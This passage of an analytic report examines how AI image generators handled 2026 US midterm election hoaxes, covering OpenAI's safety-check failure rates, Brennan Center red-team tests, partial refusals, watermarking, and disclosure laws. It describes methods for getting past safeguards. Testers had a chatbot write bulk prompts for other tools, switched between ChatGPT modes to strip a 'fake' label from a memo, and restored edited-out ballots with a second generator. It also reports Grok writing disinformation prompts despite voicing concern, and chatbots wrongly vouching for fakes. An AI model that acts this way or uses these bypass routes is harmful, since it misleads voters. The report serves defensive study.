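In instant mode, 27 of the 685 violating pictures got past both checks. The output check missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, about 2.9%, or 20 pictures, would have got past both. A picture that got past one check was therefore somewhat more likely to get past the other. This evidence is thin, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one test in twenty.

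Some overlap is unsurprising because both checks apply the same policy. The grader applies it too, so the 685 pictures don't show a more important kind of overlap. They exclude any deceptive picture that the policy permits or that the grader and both checks all misjudge.

Almost as many violating pictures got past the checks in thinking mode as in instant mode, even though thinking mode made far fewer. For every 1,000 hostile requests, instant mode made about 220 violating pictures, and the checks missed 9. Thinking mode made 67, and the checks missed 8.

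The checks therefore performed worse on the pictures that thinking mode made. The prompt check caught 47.8%, down from 77.2%, and the output check caught 76.9%, down from 87.3%. Overlapping mistakes don't explain the decline, because 58 pictures got past both checks and about as many, 56, would have done so if the mistakes were unrelated. The most likely reason is that thinking mode had already turned the obvious requests into harmless pictures, which left the checks with those that are hard to recognise. A request that sounds innocent enough to get past the generator's own training will probably get past a prompt check too.

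The checks caught a smaller share of violating pictures in thinking mode than in instant mode, which limits what a developer gains by combining safeguards. If the share had been the same, about 18 violating pictures would have remained instead of 58.

OpenAI did not report how many permitted pictures the checks on Images 2.0 would have blocked. In instant mode, the generator made 2,427 pictures that broke no rule, and blocking all of them would not have lowered the safety score. OpenAI had measured over-refusal for its March 2025 generator. Without the same figure for Images 2.0, nobody outside the company can tell how much satire the checks block along with the hoaxes.

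A low failure rate also protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each hostile request had an independent 0.87% chance of success, a user would have about an even chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in 80 requests. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might suspend the account before any request succeeded.

### Political pictures in the September test

OpenAI compared two new Images 2.5 models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with Images 2.0 and reported results for nine categories, three of which are in the table. Each row divides the hostile requests into those that led to a permitted picture, those that the checks blocked, and those that showed the user a forbidden picture.

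| Category | Model | Permitted picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Political | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Other | Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Other | Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
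| Sexual | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The political failure rates are consistent with one, two and three failures in 282 requests, too few to establish an improvement. Sunburst's true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%. OpenAI would have needed roughly 2,000 political requests for each model to have a good chance of confirming a fall from 1.06% to 0.35%.

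The rates also depend heavily on the test. Across all categories, Images 2.0 showed forbidden pictures on 1.64% of requests in September, almost twice its rate in April. OpenAI may have used harder requests or a stricter grader the second time.

OpenAI may not count a compromising picture of a politician in its political category. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the model. Failure rates in "Other" were higher, consistent with 15 failures for Sunburst and 14 for Flare in about 914 requests. The senator accepting an envelope of cash could belong in either category. "Other" is so mixed that its results are weak evidence about real people in particular.

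OpenAI's checks blocked almost nine in ten of the hostile sexual requests but fewer than one in ten of the political ones, because the generator usually produced a picture for a political request that the grader rated permissible. The generator may have been good at turning political hoaxes into something harmless, or OpenAI's policy, as the grader applied it, may have permitted much of what a hoaxer would want.

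Outside evidence suggests a permissive policy. When NewsGuard tested ChatGPT's new generator on false and disparaging claims about midterm candidates, it obtained pictures supporting the claims in 80% of cases, so the generator can't have turned most of the requests into something harmless. In NewsGuard's 2024 test, when OpenAI still blocked images of politicians, DALL·E 3 made such pictures in only 10% of cases. The two tests used different claims, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of claims alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 80%.

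### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated its image tests in October. The tests focused more on voting scenes and official documents than on candidates. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, explained the method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

The testers first asked six chatbots about election conspiracy theories while posing as sympathisers. The chatbots disputed every theory, even when pressed. Half of their answers, however, contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Norden had expected worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

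The testers then asked for help in faking evidence for the same theories. All the chatbots advised them on how to word requests so that the results would convince people. To see whether someone could produce fakes in bulk, the testers also asked for a hundred ready-made requests that would work in any tool. Most chatbots refused. Grok warned that some of the requests could lead to civil unrest but wrote them anyway. In later runs it dropped its earlier remark that election disinformation was not a forbidden activity, but it still wrote the requests.

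Finally, the testers gave the requests to the image, video and audio tools. Every tool made what Norden called "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, many of them convincing. According to Ahmed, they included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on people registering voters, and a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) concluded from tests of six popular models that people can easily bypass the safeguards.

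This method exposes a weakness in any check for intent. The testers told the chatbot that the requests it was writing were for disinformation, but the image generator received only a description of a scene. Most chatbots refused when told the purpose, but one that didn't refuse was enough to supply requests for all the other tools.

The results also show that a company can train a chatbot to reject a false claim without stopping its image generator from illustrating that claim. The chatbot can answer a question about voter fraud by looking up the evidence, but a request for a picture of a drop box contains no claim for it to correct.

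Few of these fakes needed to show a politician. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate also found that every generator it tested could be used to make misleading images of voting, but only some could be used to make them of candidates. Rules about real people can still matter, because the tools sometimes added real officials to a scene without being asked. They also added government seals, and Norden thought the text in the pictures had become very convincing, though a couple of years earlier it would have given many fakes away.

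Norden didn't give a failure rate for each tool, so his account shows that a determined user could get such pictures but not how much effort it took. It also doesn't show how many people would have believed them. Chatbots would have been little help to a voter who had doubts, because most failed to recognise AI-made images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found the same again in October.

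When Ahmed and Doyle repeated the image tests that month, only OpenAI's safeguards had clearly improved. Two companies had made convincing fakes easier to produce and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI had refused in April to make a fake draft of an executive order restricting mail voting, but this time it made one, with some garbled text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though they kept an invisible one.

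Meta's generator refused once in April and produced a picture once in October, but this may not reflect a change of policy, because generators can respond differently to the same request on different days. Gemini's missing watermark is better evidence of a deliberate change, because Google decides whether to add one.

### Refusals that leave most of the picture

In the Brennan Center's tests, the tools often made most of what the testers asked for instead of refusing, but left out the detail that made the scene incriminating. Ahmed objected to this because users can easily put the detail back. The testers did so by using Gemini to restore the ballots that Runway had replaced with ordinary mail.

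A partial refusal still does the difficult part of the hoaxer's work. The lighting, setting, posture and realism are finished, and only a small object is missing. The user can then take the picture to another generator and ask for an edit that sounds trivial. That generator checks a prompt about changing some envelopes and a photo of a person posting letters, and neither contains much sign of election fraud because the first generator removed it.

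An output check at the second generator would be more likely to catch the deception, since it would examine the complete scene. But it would have to recognise fraud from the picture alone, and voters put mail ballots into drop boxes at every US election. The number of ballots in the person's hand may be the only thing that makes the picture deceptive.

Better editing tools make such repairs easier. With Images 2.5, users can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. This helps honest users fix family photographs, but a hoaxer can also use it to make the changes a model left out when it partly refused a request.

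Partial refusals also make OpenAI's test results harder to interpret. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, which is close to what Runway did with the ballots. The grader judged each picture on its own, so it would count a scene with ordinary mail as safe even if another generator could add the ballots in one step. About 93% of thinking mode's pictures broke no rule, but some of those may have been nearly finished versions of a forbidden picture.

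Ahmed suggested that an outright refusal may sometimes be the best answer. It gives the hoaxer no image to work from. It is also clearer for honest users, who may not notice that a generator has replaced an object they asked for. But those users then get no image, and when OpenAI added refusals by the chat model in 2025, over-refusal rose sharply on requests that resembled forbidden ones. Changing the request avoids that drawback only if the change is hard to reverse.

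### When one mode is weaker than the other

The testers got the fake Homeland Security memo by using two versions of ChatGPT. They first asked for a government document showing that officials had covered up election fraud in 2024. According to Hendrix's interview with Norden, the slower version declined but offered to make the memo as a joke, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security" and with a mark saying it was fake. The testers accepted, then asked the faster version to remove the mark and correct the department's name, which it did immediately.

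The slower version's response was reasonable by its own standards, since a memo from an invented department is plainly satire and the label made that clearer. But the document already had the layout, letterhead and official language of a real one, so two small edits were enough to turn the joke into a forgery. Norden said that the tools were, in their own way, helping the testers get around the safeguards.

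If a user can choose between two modes, the product protects voters only as well as the weaker mode does. Suppose the slower mode stops 95 of every 100 hoaxes and the faster one stops 60. A hoaxer who discovers this will use the faster mode, and the slower mode's stricter checks will mostly affect people who don't know the difference. The hoaxer can also combine the two, as the testers did, by drafting the document in the mode that writes better and finishing it in the mode that checks edits less carefully.

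OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 don't show any such gap, since both modes let through a forbidden picture on a little under 1% of hostile requests. But the figures are averages over every category, so the two modes can still fail on different requests, and a user who can switch between them needs only one to fail. OpenAI also tested each request within a single mode, so its results don't cover a document that starts in one mode and ends in the other. Some of the Brennan Center's tests may have used an earlier generator, because they began in February and OpenAI introduced Images 2.0 in April.

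Requests to remove a label are hard to screen by their text alone, because many people want to remove a mark from their own design. In September, OpenAI began analyzing pictures and requests together. That may be why the faster version no longer removed the label in October, though OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change.

### Cartoons in place of photographs

By October, ChatGPT consistently drew cartoons when the Brennan Center's testers asked for scenes of election fraud. In the earlier tests, it had occasionally made realistic fakes.

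A cartoon is harder to turn into a deceptive photograph than a picture with one missing object. To restore the ballots, a second generator only had to add them to an existing photograph. To make a convincing photograph from a cartoon of ballot fraud, it would have to generate the whole fraudulent scene realistically, so its own checks would cover the whole scene. If those checks are weak, the user could have requested the photograph there in the first place, and the cartoon gave them no advantage.

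Drawing a cartoon also spares the developer from guessing what the user intends. A hoaxer, a teacher explaining election security and someone making a joke all get a cartoon, which the teacher and the person joking can often use. Midjourney blocked images of Trump and Biden partly to avoid such guesses, but the block left honest users without a picture.

Some honest users lose out. A poll-worker trainer might want a realistic picture of a tampered ballot box, and a parody of a news photograph may not work as a drawing. The loss seems modest, since few people have an honest need for photorealistic pictures of election fraud that didn't happen. A cartoon can still spread a false claim, even if nobody mistakes it for evidence.

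The improvement came late, with OpenAI's cartoons appearing about a month before the vote on 3 November. The Brennan Center had published its study in August and contacted all the major AI companies the same day. Norden said those that had replied were receptive, but it is unclear whether the study prompted the cartoons.

Ahmed treats the cartoons as proof that companies can fix much of the problem with modest changes. That seems right for voting scenes. OpenAI didn't have to stop drawing ballots or voters, and it closed the gap between its two modes within weeks of an outside report on that gap. Several competitors with similar resources changed little.

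### Why candidates are harder than ballots

The cartoon rule does not cover every damaging picture of a candidate. The Brennan Center reported that ChatGPT drew election fraud as a cartoon, and a few days later in the same month, NewsGuard reported that it still made pictures supporting false claims about real candidates. Some of these pictures may also have been cartoons, since a drawing can illustrate a false claim.

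False stories about voting are easier to anticipate. Norden observed that the same ones recur at every election: somebody stuffs a ballot box, mail ballots are fraudulent, or new ballots appear after the polls close. A developer can describe such scenes in a rule months in advance, and software can recognise the ballots, boxes and official letterheads in them.

A false claim about a candidate is often new, and a picture of it may contain nothing suspicious. Candidates shake hands, visit hospitals and accept envelopes. To tell a hoax from an illustration of a real event, a developer would have to find out whether the event took place. A generator with web access could search for reports of it, and the thinking mode of Images 2.0 can already use live search results when making a picture. But a hoax invented that morning has no fact-check yet, and a race for county commissioner may have no news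 coverage.

Both kinds of claim circulated in the midterms. EconoTimes reports that by 26 October NewsGuard had recorded 32 false claims about the election on 12 platforms, 14 of which alleged election fraud. The list isn't limited to AI-made material, but it suggests that even a perfect safeguard for voting scenes would leave more than half of the false claims untouched.

OpenAI could extend the cartoon rule to any invented scene involving a real political figure who hasn't consented. The software would need to identify who is in the picture and whether it looks like a photograph, but it wouldn't need to determine whether the event happened or what the user intends. Users could still make a cartoon of the senator with the envelope, or a birthday card with a drawing of the president and the rival shaking hands. The rule would also block photorealistic satire, and it would work only for politicians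 the software can recognise, which again leaves out most candidates for county commissioner.

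## Can watermarks, labels and platform rules do the work instead?

A provenance mark works even if nobody knows who is in a picture or what the user intends. If every AI picture carried one, a developer could allow even a photorealistic picture of the senator with the envelope, and viewers could find out that AI had made it. The mark would protect a candidate for county commissioner as well as it would protect a president, which a blocklist cannot do. But the generator has to add the mark, the mark has to survive copying, and someone has to read it and tell viewers.

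### How the marks work

C2PA metadata is a signed record of a picture's origin, named after the industry group behind the standard, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes or edits the picture writes the record, computes a hash (a short code derived from the file's contents) and signs both with a cryptographic key. If a checker later computes the same hash and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the picture or the record since the signing. The record can still be false, because the signer decides what to write in it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the standard does not require signers to declare that AI made a picture.

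An invisible watermark is hidden in an image's pixels. Google's version, SynthID, uses one neural network to make changes too small for people to see and another to look for them. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that the first network works on the finished picture, so a developer can use it with any image generator. A stronger watermark is easier to find but more likely to spoil the picture.

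A visible mark is a logo or a line of text in the picture, and it is the only kind a viewer can read without software. But it is easy to crop out, and Gowal and colleagues consider visible marks ineffective now that neural networks can erase them.

### What survives a screenshot

Nemecek and colleagues measured how well Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta, survives ordinary handling. They made 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion and hid a 256-bit code in each. The detector counted a watermark as present if it read at least 75% of the bits correctly. An unmarked picture matches about half the bits by chance, and if its bits are random, the chance that it matches 75% is far below one in a trillion.

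The researchers then compressed the pictures, cropped them by 10%, or put them through a simulated screenshot that shrank, compressed and enlarged them. The detector found the watermark in all 1,500 altered pictures, and the worst-affected picture kept 90% of the watermark's bits. The table compares these results with those for the other two kinds of mark.

| | C2PA metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible mark |
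|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Fails, because the hash no longer matches | Survived in 500 of 500 | Survives |
| Cropping | Fails, unless the editing software signs a new record | Survived in 500 of 500 (10% crop) | Survives only if the crop leaves it in |
| Screenshot | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Survived in 500 of 500 (simulated) | Survives |
| Who can read it | Anyone with a C2PA checker | Anyone with access to the right detector | Anyone |

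These results cover one watermark under mild changes, and SynthID may do better or worse. They are also weak evidence about deliberate removal. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier research showing that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. An invisible watermark therefore protects well against someone who innocently reposts a picture, but less well against the person who made it to deceive. Users of an open-weight model can often turn the watermarking off.

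The two hidden marks can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues gave their watermarked AI pictures a valid C2PA record that mentioned only a human edit. The public checking site for Content Credentials, the consumer name for C2PA records, displayed a sample picture as human-edited because it checks only the metadata, not the watermark. A signed record can thus make a fake look more trustworthy than it would with no record. Checking both marks together is a fairly simple remedy, and it allowed the researchers to classify all 3,500 test pictures correctly.

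### Who adds them

Marking was patchy until recently. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the 2025 study that prompted 50 image systems for a picture of Trump in a fast-food restaurant found adequate watermarking in only 38% of them and C2PA-style labelling in 18%.

The largest developers have since done more. OpenAI joined the SynthID programme in May 2026, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. By September it was combining SynthID with C2PA metadata in ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and the version it sells to programmers, though it acknowledged that there is "no single solution to provenance". Google had put SynthID on more than 20 billion items by the time it published *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

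Google, by contrast, had removed visible marks from Gemini's pictures by the time of Ahmed's October tests. Specialists lost little because the invisible watermark remained, but voters scrolling past a picture of a candidate lost the only mark they could see without checking for it.

As more AI pictures carry marks, people are more tempted to treat an unmarked picture as genuine, but a hoaxer can choose a generator that adds no mark.

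### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than legislators first planned. It applies to developers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these developers must put a hidden mark in AI-made pictures, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals cannot sue, so a candidate has no claim under the act against a developer that left a damaging fake unmarked.

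Eight weeks later the state rewrote the act through Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version covers any generator available to the public in California, however few users it has. The new version also drops the duty to offer a visible mark. Neither version required Google to keep a visible mark on every Gemini picture.

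According to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), the hidden mark must record the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique number for the item. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though developers have to add it only where technically feasible. They must also keep offering a free tool that checks for their own marks and generally may not reveal personal information.

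The law therefore lets people trace a picture to a company's software but not to the person who requested it. A voter might learn that a particular version of ChatGPT made the picture of the senator on Tuesday afternoon, but not that someone working for the senator's rival asked for it. The developer may be able to match the unique number to an account in its records, but the marking rules do not require this.

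Platforms had no duties under the act during the midterms. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for large platforms and for sites that host models for download, and 2028 for makers of cameras and phones. The 2025 amendment that added these duties will require large platforms to check users' posts for standard provenance data, show when it is there, and not knowingly remove it.

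The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act began to apply on the same weekend in August, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that every developer offering its products in the Union had to make its AI content detectable by 2 December. The 82 companies and organisations that had signed the relevant part of a voluntary code also agreed to build a detector.

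Unlike California's act, the European act also puts a duty on some of the people who use AI. Article 50 requires them to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with a lighter requirement for evident satire and an exemption for purely personal, non-professional use. Had this rule applied in 2024, it would probably have required the French parties to label their more realistic AI pictures, but a hobbyist who posted fakes of Macron for fun would have been exempt.

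### Can anyone read the marks?

Soon after the two laws took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney. Seven did not seem to have one. Only one of the six detectors they found recognised every test picture from its own company's generator.

Many voters would ask a chatbot instead. To test how well that works, the Brennan Center made fake election pictures with AI tools, showed them to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about pictures they had made themselves. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that some linked the fakes to real events and credited them to real photographers. A voter who asked could therefore become more convinced that a fake was real.

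The testers repeated the exercise after California's law took effect. Norden said that only Gemini had improved, because it now checked the metadata. It also answered more cautiously, describing what the metadata showed and advising users to look for other sources. In October, Ahmed found that most chatbots still did not check for the labels that the law requires.

Until its developer connects it to a detector, a chatbot can only guess from a picture's appearance, even if the watermark has survived copying. Norden also complained that one company's tool may be unable to read another's marks. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, describes Gemini's SynthID check as covering Google's own models, although OpenAI now uses the same technology. Senate Bill 1000 requires marks to follow widely recognised industry standards, which may eventually help.

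A fake picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal while his whereabouts were unknown. When people searching for him asked Google's AI Mode about the picture, it identified it as authentic, according to NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI*. The news agency AFP then traced the picture to a web developer who had made it with Google's own generator. RNZ (2025) reports that it drew more than a million views, and that the developer, shocked by the number of shares, added "AI generated" to his post.

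Google says it puts a SynthID watermark on every picture its AI makes, so this one presumably had the mark from the start. That would have made it highly traceable, but it still spread to a very large audience. The watermark could have helped only if a platform or search tool had checked for it before people shared the picture.

Chatbots can also misreport the result even when they check for a watermark. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photograph, and The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from Gemini about whether it contained a SynthID watermark. That July, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that Gemini could mix up its results for different pictures in one conversation. Google fixed the fault the same month. According to Google, Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning", so its answer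 can be wrong even when the detector is right.

SynthID has had successes too. It helped expose a viral deepfake of the Republican senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026. In a small test by eWeek, Gemini recognised a Google picture after cropping, though it missed another AI picture.

When an image has no watermark, the alternative is a general detector that looks for signs of AI. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five of these. Together they classified 13.33% of authentic images as AI-made, and the worst did so 40% of the time. A politician could cite such a result to dismiss a damaging but genuine photograph. A watermark detector is much less likely to flag an authentic image, but it cannot identify a fake that never had a watermark.

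### What platforms ask of people who post

Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* notes that YouTube, Meta and TikTok all ask creators to label some AI content. The rules in force in 2025 differed. YouTube required uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic video, such as a real person appearing to do something they hadn't done, and put a more prominent label on election content. Meta required labels on realistic video and audio but relied mainly on automatic detection for still images. Sponsors of political advertisements on Meta also had to disclose realistic AI images.

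TikTok had the strictest rules. It required labels on realistic AI pictures and banned some even if they were labelled, including those that falsely showed a public figure endorsing something. X had no general labelling requirement. It prohibited deceptive synthetic media likely to cause serious harm, and otherwise relied heavily on Community Notes, the fact-checks its users write.

For example, TikTok's rules called for removing a fake picture of a senator endorsing a rival, while Instagram would probably have kept it, with a label if the software detected AI. On X, much would have depended on whether users wrote a note in time.

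Someone who wants to deceive voters will not label their own fakes, so automatic labels matter most. Indicator tested them in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

For the second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator posted more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts on their platforms, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 pictures. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Part of the problem lay with the generators, since Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to pictures from its own website, although it sits on C2PA's steering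 committee.

Whether a post got a label also depended on the device used to upload it. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, said some platforms sometimes use C2PA data only internally. The audits gave the platforms a fairly easy task, because the pictures came from well-known companies that had promised to mark them. Images from a hoaxer who picked a generator that doesn't mark its output would go unlabeled more often than Indicator's did.

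A label also shows only whether AI was involved, not whether the senator took a bribe. The same label may appear on an invented scene and on a real photograph whose background was tidied up by AI. Even with its AI disclosures, the fake family photograph of Abdul El-Sayed could give viewers a false idea of the people around him. A developer that relies on marks therefore addresses the objection that viewers may mistake such pictures for photographs, but leaves defamation and consent to its other rules.

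### Why labels don't follow copies

A label attached to one post can be missing from other posts of the same image. X users fact-checked a fake picture of Trump at a cookout in one post but not in two earlier ones. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, X had said that a note on an image would appear automatically on other posts with matching media.

The center did not establish why the matching failed. The software may not have recognised the copies as the same picture, since cropping or compressing it changes the file. Even perfect matching would have worked only inside X. If someone saved the picture and sent it to a family group on another service, the note would not have appeared there.

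An invisible watermark is better in this respect because it stays in the picture when the picture is copied. X, or any other service with access to the detector, could in principle have used one to recognise every copy as AI-made. However, a person had looked at the claim and explained in the note what was wrong with it, which a watermark cannot do.

### What became of the Munich accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, ahead of that year's elections, 20 technology companies signed the voluntary accord on deceptive AI election content that Midjourney did not join. The signatories included both companies that make images and companies that circulate them, among them Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI, TikTok and X. They promised to develop ways of marking and tracing AI content, such as watermarks and signed metadata, to try to detect deceptive election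 material on their services, and to be open about how they handled it. The accord set no targets or penalties.

The Munich signatories did more to add marks than to show them to the public. Google and OpenAI now use both C2PA and SynthID. But signatories owned four of the five platforms in Indicator's first audit, 20 months after Munich, and those platforms missed most of the AI content. Pinterest, which was not an original signatory, performed best, at 55%. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator after its second audit that voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures for Instagram support it.

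By August 2026 Norden could no longer find the accord's website, and he knew of no recent reporting on how the companies were keeping their promises. He thought they were no longer being held to those promises because the political climate had changed. The accord was written for the 2024 elections, so its signatories broke no promise by letting it lapse. But the platforms went into the midterms without an active joint pledge of that kind. Developers were by then legally required to add marks to their images, but California's act would not require platforms to show those marks to voters until January 2027.
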